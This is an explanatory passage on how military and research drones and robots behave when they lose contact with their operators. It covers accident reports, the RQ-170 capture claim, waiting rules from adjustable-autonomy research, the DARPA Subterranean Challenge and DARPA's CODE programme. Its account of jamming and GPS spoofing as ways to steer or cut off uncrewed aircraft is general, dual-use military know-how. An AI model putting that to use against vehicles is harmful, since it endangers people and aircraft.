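Some aircraft did not follow any lost-link profile. The Predator lost over Afghanistan in July 2011, discussed earlier, was flying straight and level in clear weather when its downlink failed. The U.S. Air Force board found that it never started its profile. The early radar search found nothing, which suggests that the aircraft was already down. General Atomics thought the most likely explanation was a single catastrophic failure that ended both the link and control of the aircraft. The possible sources were two circuit boards in the primary control module (a central flight-control computer) or the cable that powered the module. A navigation unit had failed about six hours into the flight, but the aircraft had been navigating normally on its backup. Without wreckage, the board president could not determine a cause.

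Six years later, on 21 August 2017, another Predator lost its link at 13,000 feet in the Central Command area. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on that crash draws on more evidence, because troops recovered the wreck. The crew were still troubleshooting when radar controllers told them the aircraft had crashed. Investigators found no evidence that it had tried to fly its emergency mission. Its primary control module behaved erratically in post-crash tests, and the board president concluded that the module had failed.

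Technicians had installed that module only six days before the crash, after the previous one malfunctioned in routine checks. General Atomics thought the new one had probably been damaged in shipping or storage. As evidence against this, the president noted that the aircraft had passed its checks and flown normally for about 90 minutes under that crew, and that the technician who installed the module reported no problem with it. The loss, including environmental clean-up, came to $5,269,650.

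Two weeks later, on 4 September, a third Predator disappeared. A new crew lost the link about a minute after taking their seats, when the aircraft was at 13,000 feet and some 16 hours into its mission. Controllers searched by radar, and the crew of a nearby fighter looked around its last known position and along its profile route. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the loss, none of them detected it with certainty. Nobody found the wreckage, and the recordings showed nothing wrong before the link failed. The board president found only that the link had failed and the crew had not regained it, for unknown reasons. The estimated cost was $4.09 million.

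*Predator Dropped Comm Link*, an article by Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a similar loss of a $3.9 million Predator in Afghanistan. The board ruled out weather, icing, the crew's performance, fuel starvation and maintenance, but few other causes. The magazine's *System Malfunctions Led to Reaper Crash* shows how a lost link can be a late symptom of another problem. In that 2013 accident, the Reaper's satellite and inertial navigation failed and its autopilot received invalid data about the aircraft's orientation. The Reaper became uncontrollable, and the crew lost the link while turning it around.

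The lost-link profile has little chance of working in cases like these, because it is designed for a working aircraft and depends on the same computers, sensors and power supply that may have failed. The crew see frozen screens whether the link or the aircraft has failed. Calling radar controllers early, as the 2011 crew did, is one of the few ways to find out which.

### What the accident reports leave out

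Investigators do not usually write an accident report when a drone loses its link, circles, reconnects and lands normally. They did report on the two British AR5 flights described earlier, although the aircraft landed safely both times. Someone who read only the American reports could easily conclude that lost-link profiles seldom work.

The same reports contain evidence against that conclusion. The president of the March 2016 board wrote that the downlink was lost too often for this to count as a significant factor in the crash, though he gave no rate. The Predator that vanished in September 2017 had flown 25,002 hours, and the one that crashed two weeks before it had flown 19,547. If downlinks failed as often as he believed, both aircraft had probably lost the link many times and returned safely each time. But without a count of lost links, nobody outside the Air Force can work out what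 share ended in a crash.

The accident record also leaves out errors that did no harm. If the other Reaper had stayed off high power in May 2017, the landing crew would probably have landed normally and never learned that the wrong profile was on board. Crews may therefore leave outdated profiles on aircraft much more often than the accidents suggest.

Investigators have the least evidence about the minutes after the downlink is lost, because the ground station records only what the aircraft sends down. For that period they depend on radar, other aircraft or wreckage, none of which helped in the September 2017 case. Five of these investigation boards also began work eight to eleven months after the accident, by which time neither member of the April 2015 crew could remember which frequency they had set.

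### Aircraft that flew where nobody expected

Uncrewed vehicles that stray become publicly known because people outside the unit notice them. On 13 September 2009 a US fighter shot down a Reaper drone over northern Afghanistan after the Reaper's crew lost control of it during a combat mission. The drone was on course to leave Afghan airspace, and shooting it down was the only way left to stop it.

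In August 2010 a Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter on a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland, lost its link and flew about 23 miles into restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control from a different ground station after roughly half an hour and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept the helicopter from following its lost-link procedure.

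An Army Shadow that lost contact after taking off from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, in January 2017 strayed much farther, and turned up in a tree in Colorado, about 1,000 km away. Flying that distance at 130 km/h in still air takes more than seven hours. A Shadow following the profile described earlier would have come down at its holding point long before then.

These three aircraft kept flying with nobody in control, which endangers more people than an early crash in a remote area. A lost-link profile therefore needs a backup in case the aircraft does not follow it. A fighter was available over Afghanistan, but over Arizona the crew had only the Shadow's own systems, which did not bring it down.

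### The drone that Iran captured

On 4 December 2011 Iran announced that it had brought down an American stealth reconnaissance drone, the RQ-170 Sentinel. Days later Iranian state television showed an aircraft that looked mostly intact, with its underside hidden behind banners. Iranian officials credited an electronic warfare unit. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had first cut the drone's link, so that it fell back on its autopilot. He claimed that they then falsified its satellite navigation signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan.

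American officials acknowledged that the operators had lost control of a drone, but they attributed this to a malfunction and said they had no indication that Iran had caused it. President Obama publicly asked for the aircraft back, which confirmed it was American.

Independent engineers disagreed about how much of the Iranian account was possible. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and his group at the University of Texas at Austin used false satellite signals to mislead a small civilian helicopter drone. That drone relied on the open civil signal. Military receivers can use an encrypted signal that is much harder to counterfeit, and a large military drone normally has other ways to track its movement. The experiment made one part of the Iranian account plausible for some drones but did not show that it had happened to this one. Iran's pictures show only that the aircraft reached the ground in fairly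 good condition. A malfunction followed by a shallow glide could also explain that, though it would have taken some luck.

The engineer's claim about the link is easier to believe than his claim about navigation, because jamming a link is much simpler than steering an aircraft with false signals. Regardless of who was right about the RQ-170, anyone who can cut a drone's link can choose when its lost-link profile starts, and therefore where the aircraft is at that moment. If a drone is watching a road and its profile is to return home, jamming alone may be enough to send it away.

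An enemy who has watched earlier link failures may also be able to predict how an aircraft will respond. If it always climbs to the same height and flies to the same holding point, the enemy has time to prepare for its arrival. Units can reduce this risk by changing routes and holding points between flights and keeping the current ones secret.

Operators can't make the lost-link response unpredictable to everyone, because air traffic controllers still need the route. Crews need to know it too. In May 2017, a landing crew realised that their Reaper was on the wrong profile only because they knew where the right one led. Frequent changes also mean more versions to load, send and check, and that Reaper was lost because two versions were mixed up. A fixed, well-known profile is probably safer for flights far from any enemy. The case for changing the profile is much stronger near an enemy, provided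 that the crew can confirm which version is on board.

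## Choosing between waiting for the operator and acting alone

A lost-link profile determines where an aircraft flies when nobody can command it, but it does not cover the other decisions an operator would have made during the flight. For example, a drone may lose its link while watching a convoy that then turns off the road. The drone can wait for the link to return, decide for itself whether to follow, or fly back to where the link last worked and ask the operator.

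If the drone waits, the convoy may be gone before anybody answers. Acting alone takes no time, but the operator may have information that isn't on board, such as who else is watching the convoy. Flying back gets a human answer at a fairly predictable time, but the drone loses sight of the convoy. Flying back helps only if distance, terrain or a local jammer broke the link. If the ground station has lost power, the drone will find no signal anywhere.

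### Asking, buying time, then deciding

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) examines this choice carefully, using software that managed office meetings. At the University of Southern California, a software assistant called Friday acted for each researcher. Friday's tasks included telling colleagues whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user knew the answer best but did not always respond, and while Friday waited for a reply, the colleagues sat in the meeting room.

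The first version of Friday, a software assistant, learned from users' past choices when to hand them a decision, then waited however long they took to answer. People wasted time in meeting rooms during these waits, so the researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. One user's Friday then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another user's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. The limit was the same for every decision, however much damage a wrong guess could do.

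The researchers replaced the fixed limit with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps. Some steps hand the decision to a person or back to the software. Others change the team's plans to allow more time, for example by delaying the meeting by 15 minutes. The researchers write "H(5)A" for asking the human, waiting up to five minutes and then letting the agent decide. In a longer strategy, the agent asks, delays the meeting, keeps waiting, and only then decides. A drone might gain time by slowing down, or by having a second drone follow the convoy.

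To compare strategies, they calculate the average result of each. For asking and then deciding alone at time T, with decision quality held constant, the formula is:

average value = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_human − W(t)] dt + (1 − P(T)) × [Q_agent − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time t, and P(T) is the probability that it arrives by T. Q is the quality of each party's decision, and W is the total penalty for waiting so far. The first term covers cases where the operator answers by T, and the second covers the rest.

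For a small meeting with the user in the office, the model assigned a value of 14.8 to deciding alone, −277 to asking and waiting indefinitely, and 41.9 to asking and then deciding. For a large meeting with the user out of the department, asking first had no more value than deciding alone, because an answer was unlikely to come in time. Extra time for a reply helped most when the chance of a reply was moderate, because it makes little difference when the person is almost certain to reply or almost certain not to.

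Ten researchers used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the earlier serious mistakes. But they were judging their own software, in an office where the worst outcome was annoying a division director, so the trial is weak evidence of how well their numbers would apply to a drone. The method carries over more easily because it only needs estimates of the same few quantities.

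### When to stop waiting

A simple rule for waiting follows from the same reasoning. Let r be the chance per minute that contact returns, L how much more a human decision is worth than the vehicle's own, and w the cost of each further minute of waiting. If the vehicle waits for one more short moment of length d, it has a chance r × d of gaining L, and it pays w × d whatever happens. The moment is worth spending if r × L × d is greater than w × d. Since d cancels, the vehicle should:

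wait while r × L > w

The rule assumes that the harm from each minute of waiting does not shrink over time and that contact does not become more likely. Otherwise a vehicle might do well to keep waiting even when the next few minutes offer little chance of contact or do more harm, because later minutes could be better.

Suppose outages last 10 minutes on average, so r is 0.1, and L is 50. Then r × L is 5 per minute. Waiting does little harm at first but more as the convoy gets further away, so that w = 1 + 0.5t after t minutes. After 8 minutes, w reaches 5, and the vehicle should then decide alone. The table compares that deadline with others, assuming that contact is equally likely to return in any minute.

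| Vehicle decides alone after | Chance that contact returns first | Average gain over deciding at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 33% | 10.1 |
| 8 minutes | 55% | 12.5 |
| 16 minutes | 80% | 8.2 |
| Never | 100% | −10 |

Even with the best deadline, the vehicle decides alone in 45 percent of cases. Setting the deadline a few minutes too early does little harm. Waiting with no deadline is worse than not waiting at all, because the longest outages then cause very large losses.

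Flying back to ask the operator can be better than either waiting in place or acting alone. If a six-minute round trip reliably gets an answer, the delay reduces the drone's gain by 15, leaving 35. Under these assumptions, flying back is better than waiting in place whenever the round trip takes less than about 10 minutes.

### When a timer serves no purpose

If r and w are both constant, the comparison is the same in every minute, so a timer doesn't help. The vehicle should wait until contact returns if w is fixed at 1, and act at once if w is fixed at 6. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that the agent should leave the decision with the person indefinitely if the chance of a response stays constant and the losses from waiting do not accelerate. A real aircraft's fuel still sets a time to leave, but that deadline doesn't depend on how long the operator has been silent.

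A timer makes sense when continued silence is evidence that the outage will be long. Most outages might be brief, such as the one-second interruption by a mountain peak, while a few might last many minutes. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely the outage is to be one of the long ones, so r falls.

How long an aircraft should fly on its last command before starting its lost-link profile depends on how dangerous flying on is and how soon the link is likely to return. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine outages in ten last three seconds on average and the tenth lasts 10 minutes. Flying on does 1 unit of expected harm per second, because the last command may be a turn towards high ground, and starting the profile needlessly does 50. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the chance of contact returning is above 2 percent per second. That chance starts at about 30 percent and falls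 below 2 percent after about 15 seconds. The Shadow also waits 15 seconds, but this example is not evidence of how its designers chose that delay. An aircraft cruising steadily over the sea can safely wait longer than one descending among hills, and an aircraft whose link often drops for 20 seconds needs a longer delay than one whose link rarely does.

### What jamming does to the calculation

A planner estimates r from past outages, but an enemy with a jammer can change it. If jamming stretches the average outage from 10 minutes to 50, r falls to 0.02 and r × L falls to 1, which is no more than the loss from waiting through the first minute. The vehicle should then act at once, so the enemy can remove the human from the decision by jamming for longer.

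The enemy may want the vehicle to decide alone. Someone who has parked a decoy beside a road would rather have software judge it than an experienced analyst, and can switch on the jammer just as the drone arrives. The vehicle's decision is then likely to be worse than its average, so L rises as r falls. If L rises to 200 in the example, r × L is 4 and the vehicle should wait six minutes. A planner who measured L on a test range with no opponent would tell the vehicle to decide immediately, when its judgement is least reliable.

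Since the vehicle usually can't tell jamming from an ordinary outage, one cautious approach is to set L as if an enemy had chosen the moment of the outage, and to accept some needless waiting when the outage is ordinary. Another is to let the vehicle decide alone only where a wrong decision is easy to undo. If it turns back towards base ten minutes too soon, for example, the operator can correct the mistake, so L is small and the calculation hardly matters.

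Forbidden actions should be removed from the vehicle's list of options before it compares waiting with acting. No finite penalty for a mistake can reliably prevent an action, because an enemy can always make r smaller. With L = 10,000 and r = 0.1, the vehicle would wait about 33 hours, which is longer than most drones can fly. But if jamming cut r to 0.0001, r × L would be 1 again and the vehicle would take the forbidden action at once.

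Scerri and colleagues built this into their system by letting users forbid particular actions in particular situations. The software then looked for the best strategy that obeyed these bans. One user might forbid Friday from deciding anything alone in the five minutes before a meeting. If every action in some situation was forbidden, the software had to avoid any step that might lead there. A drone forbidden to come down outside a named area, for example, must head for that area while it still has enough fuel to reach it. The pre-set mission rules in DARPA's CODE programme and the legal limits on force, which later sections discuss, are bans of this kind.

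### How long a vehicle can go without attention

How soon a vehicle needs an answer depends on its neglect tolerance, the term robotics researchers use for how well a robot works alone. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, the average time it performs above a chosen standard with nobody attending to it.

Neglect tolerance was meant for people who supervise several robots in turn. If a robot needs one minute of instruction and then works acceptably for nine, it takes up a tenth of a person's attention, so one person could in principle run ten. Olsen and Goodrich call this number the fan-out. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use neglect tolerance to work out what a person can do with the time a robot leaves free. In practice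 the formula tends to overestimate how many robots one person can run, partly because people go back to a robot when they think it needs them, which may be well before it does.

During an outage, the operator neglects the vehicle without choosing to. A vehicle with a neglect time of nine minutes will usually get through a three-minute outage without needing the operator. Neglect time shrinks as the surroundings become more complicated, so the same drone might follow an empty road for an hour but need help within minutes over a town. A neglected robot's performance tends to get worse with time, which is one reason for w in the waiting rule to start low and climb.

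An operator who regains contact may also do better to wait before intervening. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* concerns swarms, large groups of simple robots that steer by their neighbours. If an operator redirects a swarm while it is still rearranging itself, the swarm may take longer to reach the new goal than if the operator had waited a while. Badly timed commands also played a part in two of the Predator accidents described earlier.

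### Robots that came back to report

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a three-year competition that ended in September 2021, tested all three options underground, where rock blocks radio. In the final, held in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, teams had 60 minutes to send robots into an unfamiliar course and find 40 objects, including backpacks, mobile phones and mannequins that represented survivors. Each team could submit only 45 reports, which left few for guesses. A report scored a point if it named the right kind of object and placed it within 5 metres of its true position. Only one person on each team, the human supervisor, could communicate with the robots once they were inside.

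*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team's robots handled lost contact. By default, a robot that lost its connection retraced its steps until it reconnected. The supervisor could instead give it a time budget for exploring out of range, between 5 and 13 minutes in the final. When the budget ran out, the robot walked back, which could take just as long, then reported what it had found and received a new task. The team thought these short trips worked better than sending robots off for most of the hour-long run, because the supervisor could redirect them after each trip.

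CERBERUS and a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, each scored 23 points. CERBERUS won the tiebreak because it scored its last point with more than a minute left, while CSIRO's team scored its last with less than 30 seconds left. The third team scored 18 and the fourth 17. In a practice run two days before the final, CERBERUS let its robots leave radio range and scored 7. The next day it kept every robot in range, explored less ground and scored 6. The organisers had rearranged the course overnight, so the one-point difference is weak evidence that leaving radio range helped.

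In the final, new obstacles blocked two CERBERUS robots as they retraced their paths, one in range of the supervisor and the other out of contact. Only the supervisor could cancel the order to go back. The supervisor saw that the robot in range was stuck, cancelled its order and sent it to explore elsewhere. The robot out of contact stayed behind its obstacle until the end of the hour, and the supervisor did not know that it was still working. Returning to ask for instructions is a poor last resort if the way back can close and the robot has no permission to try anything else.

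In an earlier round the team had the opposite problem. *CERBERUS* (2022) reports that a software fault kept sending a robot home when it should have been exploring. The supervisor eventually gave up on the robot's automatic exploration and steered it point by point, which was possible only because the link was working.

Other teams handled contact differently. The CSIRO robots had a standard task of moving towards the base until they had exchanged all their data with it. They also passed data to each other, so one robot could deliver another's finds. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) covers MARBLE, which came third. Its radio links worked better than it had expected, and its supervisor intervened manually five times. Seven of its 18 points came from pictures taken by the robots' forward cameras, so even a team that had prepared for poor communications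 got a good deal of its score because its links worked.

### How long an operator takes to answer

When contact returns, the operator has to find out what has happened before answering, and the waiting rule does not account for this delay. In the CERBERUS final, each time the supervisor switched robots, he had to request the new robot's map and sensor data and wait up to several seconds for them. Unread reports caused a much longer delay. A detector set to trigger at half the official gas concentration sent 30 reports between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. The supervisor had to work through them while directing the other robots, and he scored nothing between the fifteenth and thirty-third minutes. He was so busy that he placed only three of the team's eight radio relays, although more relays would have brought reports in sooner.

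Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, ran twelve half-hour missions at a CSIRO test site, with 16 objects hidden in each. In six missions an operator could direct the robots. In the other six the robots explored alone and the operator only checked their finds. The directed teams found 90 of 96 objects, against 81 for the robots alone, and covered about 11 percent more ground. Most of the difference came from one pair of missions, in which the directed team found 14 objects and the undirected robots found 7 after a narrow gap held them up. In other pairs the scores were close or equal. The study used only two operators, both with about 100 hours of experience with the system, and each ran the directed mission before the undirected one.

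An operator's decision may therefore be worth little during routine operation and a great deal when a robot gets stuck. L in the waiting rule should depend on the situation, and a vehicle needs some way to recognise that it is making no progress. Operators can also make things worse by intervening. One recalled an earlier cave run in which people took over because they did not trust the robots, then rolled them over and damaged them.

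In the same experiment, operators who were also directing robots took on average 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new find and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, or about 3.4 minutes in all. Operators who only checked finds took about 1.7 minutes. These times are a rough guide. Nobody had asked the operators to hurry, so an urgent question might get a faster answer. If an operator needs 3.4 minutes after contact returns, the deadline in the earlier example falls from eight minutes to about five, because the answer has lost part of its value by the time it arrives.

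Robinson and colleagues placed radio relays around the course beforehand, so their figures are for operators with a working link. The figures are probably optimistic for someone reconnecting after a blackout, who also has to catch up on what happened during it. William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied delay itself in the 1960s by having people work a remote manipulator through lags of roughly one to three seconds. The operators settled into making a small movement, stopping to see the result, and then making another. They stayed accurate but took much longer.

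DARPA built communication blackouts into an earlier competition, the Robotics Challenge, to push teams towards robots that could carry on alone. At the 2015 finals, human-shaped robots had an hour to do eight tasks, such as opening a door and turning a valve. A low-bandwidth link to each robot stayed up throughout, but the high-bandwidth link that could carry detailed sensor data was available only at intervals. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes how IHMC, the Florida research institute that came second, tried to automate parts of the tasks but ended up controlling the robot remotely. A person had to help the robot line up its model of an object with what its sensors detected, which meant waiting through several blackouts each time.

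This was a sensible choice under the waiting rule. The link was sure to return, and a slow minute lost the team only time, while a fall might have lost it far more. Blackouts encourage autonomy only if waiting through them does more harm than the mistakes a machine would make alone, and for IHMC in 2015 it did not. The team began serious work on automatic behaviour around 2016, after the competition, and its current robot goes through doors by itself in tens of seconds.

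### Planning the next contact

Recent work tries to make the return of contact predictable. If a vehicle knows that it will reach the operator in 10 minutes, it can compare L with the total penalty for waiting until then. In the earlier example that penalty is 35, so waiting gains 15. If the length of the outage is uncertain but averages 10 minutes, waiting no longer than the best deadline gains 12.5. The vehicle should be willing to wait about 12 minutes when it knows when contact will return, compared with eight when it doesn't.

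*MoRoCo* (2025) describes a system for several operators and robots that can communicate only at close range. The robots meet at intervals to pass on information, on a schedule that keeps the delay between any robot and the operators below a set limit. If an operator wants live video or direct control, the robots form a chain of relays to provide it. The researchers simulated the system with two operators and eight robots, and tested it with two operators and four real robots.

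*BodyGuards* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots that escort a moving person through unknown surroundings. Each robot meets only its two neighbours in a ring. When two robots meet, they decide whether one of them should visit the operator before their next meeting. A robot with time to spare before a meeting can keep exploring instead of waiting for its partner.

Meetings at close range should be harder to jam than a long link back to base, since a nearby transmitter is easier to pick up over noise. But they take travelling time, and a robot due somewhere in ten minutes cannot go far. An enemy who notices the pattern could also wait at the meeting place. If a robot is destroyed and misses a meeting, its neighbours have to decide how long to wait and which of them takes over its work.

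## Delegating authority to a team before contact is lost

If one member of a team goes missing, the others can share out its work only if they already have the authority to do so. DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), which ran from 2014 to 2019, tried to give that authority to teams of military aircraft. A "denied environment" is an area where an enemy blocks radio links or satellite navigation, or threatens any aircraft that enters.

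### Large crews and inflexible missiles

In an early 2015 notice, DARPA argued that most American uncrewed aircraft were poorly suited to future wars, where it expected stronger defences, contested radio frequencies and moving targets. Drones relied on their operators to respond to surprises, and their large crews were expensive and too slow for a fast-changing fight. Missiles flew without a crew but couldn't adapt when the situation changed. DARPA counted cruise missiles and decoys as uncrewed aircraft, so it wanted software that could help missiles as well as drones.

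DARPA also thought that aircraft near the enemy worked too much in isolation, depending on distant systems for navigation, targets and communications even when a nearby friendly aircraft could have helped. Under CODE, several aircraft could look at one target from different angles with different sensors, relay each other's messages, or overwhelm a defence by numbers. No single aircraft would have to carry every sensor, so losing one would do less damage to the mission.

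DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) describes the programme's aim as enabling one person to command six or more aircraft. Jean-Charles Ledé, the programme manager, compared the aircraft to wolves that hunt in packs with little communication.

### From two contractors to one

DARPA opened the competition in April 2014. It planned to spend $14.3 million on a first phase of analysis and design, $15 million on a second phase with flight demonstrations, and $25 million on a third with three series of flight tests, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014). The $54.3 million total is about the value of five Reapers like the one lost in May 2017.

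DARPA awarded the main second-phase contracts to Lockheed Martin and Raytheon (*CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air Systems*, 2016). Six smaller companies that had developed supporting technology in the first phase joined them. By then DARPA had seen the idea work only in simulation. The two teams had selected about 20 autonomous behaviours, which DARPA did not list, to help existing aircraft operate with poor communications or navigation.

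Both teams then flew the RQ-23 Tigershark, a small drone, at the Navy's China Lake range in California, with CODE software controlling its direction, altitude, speed and sensors. In January 2018 DARPA chose Raytheon alone to finish the software. Ledé said in DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) that the flights had exceeded their objectives, which were to get the test infrastructure working. He reported only "promising progress" on collaboration.

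### Supervising a team

A CODE mission commander does not steer. The work goes round in a loop:

1. Each aircraft keeps checking its own condition and its surroundings.
2. The aircraft share what they find, negotiate who should do what, and recommend a joint action.
3. The commander approves the recommendation, rejects it, or sends the team to collect more data.
4. The aircraft coordinate the details among themselves and continue checking.

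The commander can also start a new task. In an example from DARPA's 2016 announcement, the commander circles several aircraft on a screen and says "This is Group 1," then circles part of the map and says "Group 1 search this area." The software makes those aircraft a sub-team, divides the search among them, and reassigns their previous tasks to the other aircraft.

Suppose, for illustration, that six drones are each watching one road, and the commander sends three of them to search 600 square kilometres. Each flies at 120 km/h and sees a strip 2 km wide, so it covers 240 square kilometres an hour. The software assigns each drone 200 square kilometres, which takes 50 minutes to search, ignoring turns. The other three drones now have six roads to watch, so each road goes unwatched about half the time. Without the software, the commander would have to draw three search routes and rearrange the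 road patrols by hand.

The commander needs to know about the roads before agreeing to the search, so DARPA had its contractors work on ways to display the new plan along with its possible effect on other objectives. Depending on mission rules set beforehand, the software then either carries out the new plan at once or waits for the commander's approval.

The idea of delegating in this way is older than CODE. Miller argued in *Delegation Architectures* that people in charge of many capable vehicles should delegate to them rather than closely control each one. He worked at Smart Information Flow Technologies, later one of CODE's six smaller contractors. The paper's subtitle mentions "playbooks", and Ledé described CODE's tactics as "play-based". A play is a ready-made group tactic that a commander can call by name, as a sports coach does.

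### How much a commander can approve

Approving a plan needs far less radio capacity than flying an aircraft by video. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), which gives the fullest outside account of CODE's design, DARPA told developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the commander. That is too slow for the high-definition video that drones normally send, but it can carry a snapshot of 10 to 20 kilobytes in about two to three seconds. A snapshot that size is enough for an untrained person to recognise a military vehicle.

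Scharre describes a CODE video from May 2016 that shows the commander using such a link. The commander has four groups of two to four aircraft, draws a box on the screen, and tells one group to search for and destroy all anti-aircraft guns inside it. As the group finds suspected targets, it sends its classifications for the commander to confirm. Confirming a classification does not authorise an attack, so the group sends a separate strike plan. The plan includes a photograph, a 90 percent confidence that the target is a surface-to-air missile system, and a diagram of the expected damage, which shows a hospital just outside the damaged area. The commander clicks "Yes" to approve the strike.

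The commander may run out of attention before the team runs out of radio capacity. In the CSIRO experiment described earlier, operators who only checked finds took about 1.7 minutes on each. If six aircraft each reported one suspected target every 10 minutes, checking each round of reports at that rate would take 10.2 minutes, so the queue would grow even if the commander did nothing else. Mission rules that let some plans run without approval are therefore useful even when nobody is jamming the link.

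### Writing the mission rules

DARPA has described what the mission rules do but has not published a set. The table below is an invented example for a team searching an area.

| Plan the team proposes | While the link works | While it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Fly round a newly detected radar | Act at once and inform the commander | Act at once |
| Take over the search strip of a lost aircraft | Act at once and inform the commander | Act at once |
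| Leave the area to follow a convoy | Wait for approval | Stay, and record which way the convoy went |
| Attack a newly found target | Wait for approval | Do not attack, and send one aircraft back to report |

Each plan needs a separate entry for a failed link because "wait for approval" leaves unclear how the team should interpret silence. In the bottom two rows, the team treats silence as refusal but still has something useful to do.

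A rule may also be sensible once but harmful when the software applies it repeatedly. If enemy defences shoot down one aircraft out of six, the other five should probably finish searching its strip. After four losses, the same rule would send the last two aircraft over the whole area, including the part where the others disappeared. Whoever writes the rules would want to add a limit, such as ending the search when fewer than four aircraft remain.

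DARPA also wanted a team to be able to recruit CODE aircraft from friendly units nearby, for example to replace losses. A borrowed aircraft's own commander may have other plans for it. Nobody can ask that commander during an outage, so the two units would have to agree before the flight which aircraft are available and for how long.

### What the team does without its commander

Earlier aircraft that lost contact with their operators would revert to their last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). A CODE team instead keeps what DARPA calls the intent of the plan, so its aircraft can change how they pursue their goal when something unexpected happens.

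Suppose the three drones in the search example lose contact with their commander, and one of them is shot down after 20 minutes. If the others only follow their stored routes, 120 square kilometres, or a fifth of the area, will go unsearched. If they split that area between them instead, they will finish 65 minutes after the start, 15 minutes later than planned. The commander would probably have told them to do this.

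The team can also be harder to cut off than a single aircraft, because any member that can still reach the commander can pass on the others' requests. DARPA's illustrations of CODE showed relay drones linking the team to a crewed aircraft farther from the enemy.

The aircraft must still communicate with each other. Bradford Tousley, who directed the DARPA office that ran CODE, told Scharre that jamming a link over 1,000 miles is very different from jamming two missiles flying 300 metres apart. In open air, radio signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so with the same transmitter and antennas, a signal over 300 metres arrives nearly 30 million times stronger than one over 1,000 miles. The advantage shrinks as the aircraft spread out, as a search team must.

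If the team splits into two groups that cannot communicate, each may be unable to tell whether the other is behind a ridge or has been shot down. Each may then take over the other's tasks. In a search this wastes fuel, but in an attack it could send twice the planned number of weapons at one target. The groups also need a way to reconcile their plans when they regain contact, and the commander may reconnect to find two versions.

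Approvals can also go out of date. A commander may approve an action for 14:30 and lose the link at 14:10, and then a bus may park beside the target. A team that follows the plan's intent may still act unless it was given conditions that cancel the approval.

### How engineers faked the jamming

CODE's testers needed to deny the aircraft their radio links and GPS without losing control of them. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) describes the system they used. The paper is not an independent account, because Sturim was CODE's flight test lead and Lutz worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the system.

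To simulate jamming, software on each aircraft discarded incoming messages before they reached the CODE software if the aircraft was too close to an imaginary jammer. This blocked messages from neighbouring aircraft as well as the commander. An aircraft could lose and regain its links during the same test as it flew in and out of the jammer's range.

To simulate the loss of GPS, the system switched the aircraft to inertial navigation, which estimates position from the aircraft's own movements, and then added a growing error. As a result, the CODE software was working from the wrong position. If two drones search neighbouring 2 km strips and their positions are wrong by 500 metres in opposite directions, they can leave a 1 km gap between them.

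The testers also planned to add imaginary targets to the sensor data of real aircraft. A ground computer would work out whether an aircraft's sensor could have detected the target and, if so, radio the target's identity and location to the aircraft. The system would insert this information after the aircraft's target recognition software had finished. If an imaginary weapon destroyed a real vehicle on the range, the system would delete later detections of that vehicle so the team would treat it as gone.

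This is a good test of teamwork because the virtual aircraft ran the actual CODE software and made their own decisions. It is a much weaker test of finding targets, because an aircraft that is given an imaginary target's identity does not have to spot a camouflaged launcher in a poor image or tell it from a decoy.

### The Yuma flights

In late 2018, CODE aircraft underwent three weeks of ground and flight tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reported that up to six live aircraft and 24 virtual ones acted as strike aircraft against targets protected by a simulated air defence system. A mission commander gave the team its objectives and supervised it at first. The testers then denied both communications and GPS for long periods, and the team went on to find and attack targets, in simulation, without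 live human direction. These included both planned targets and ones that appeared during the mission.

At DARPA's final demonstration in February 2019, a team in a small operations centre beside the runway tracked six Tigersharks in flight and up to 14 virtual aircraft, according to DARPA. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Know the CODE to Unmanned Aircraft Program's Success* gives 24 virtual aircraft, which may be a mix-up with the 2018 figure. In four runs, the testers introduced virtual targets, threats and countermeasures, and the aircraft continued their missions when communications failed.

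DARPA called the demonstration a success but did not publish how many targets the aircraft found, missed or misidentified. Without those figures, it is hard to say how well the software worked, or whether a team under constant supervision would have done better. Four runs are also very few for testing software that has to handle surprises. Scheidt and colleagues write that nobody can test such a system exhaustively, and that statistical methods struggle to make up for the untested cases because an opponent can watch the system and invent a response that no test included.

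The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended CODE for. DARPA says the testers scaled the simulated threats to match, but it does not give the distances. Unless the testers shrank the distances in proportion to the speed, the software may have had up to ten times longer to react than it would have on the intended aircraft.

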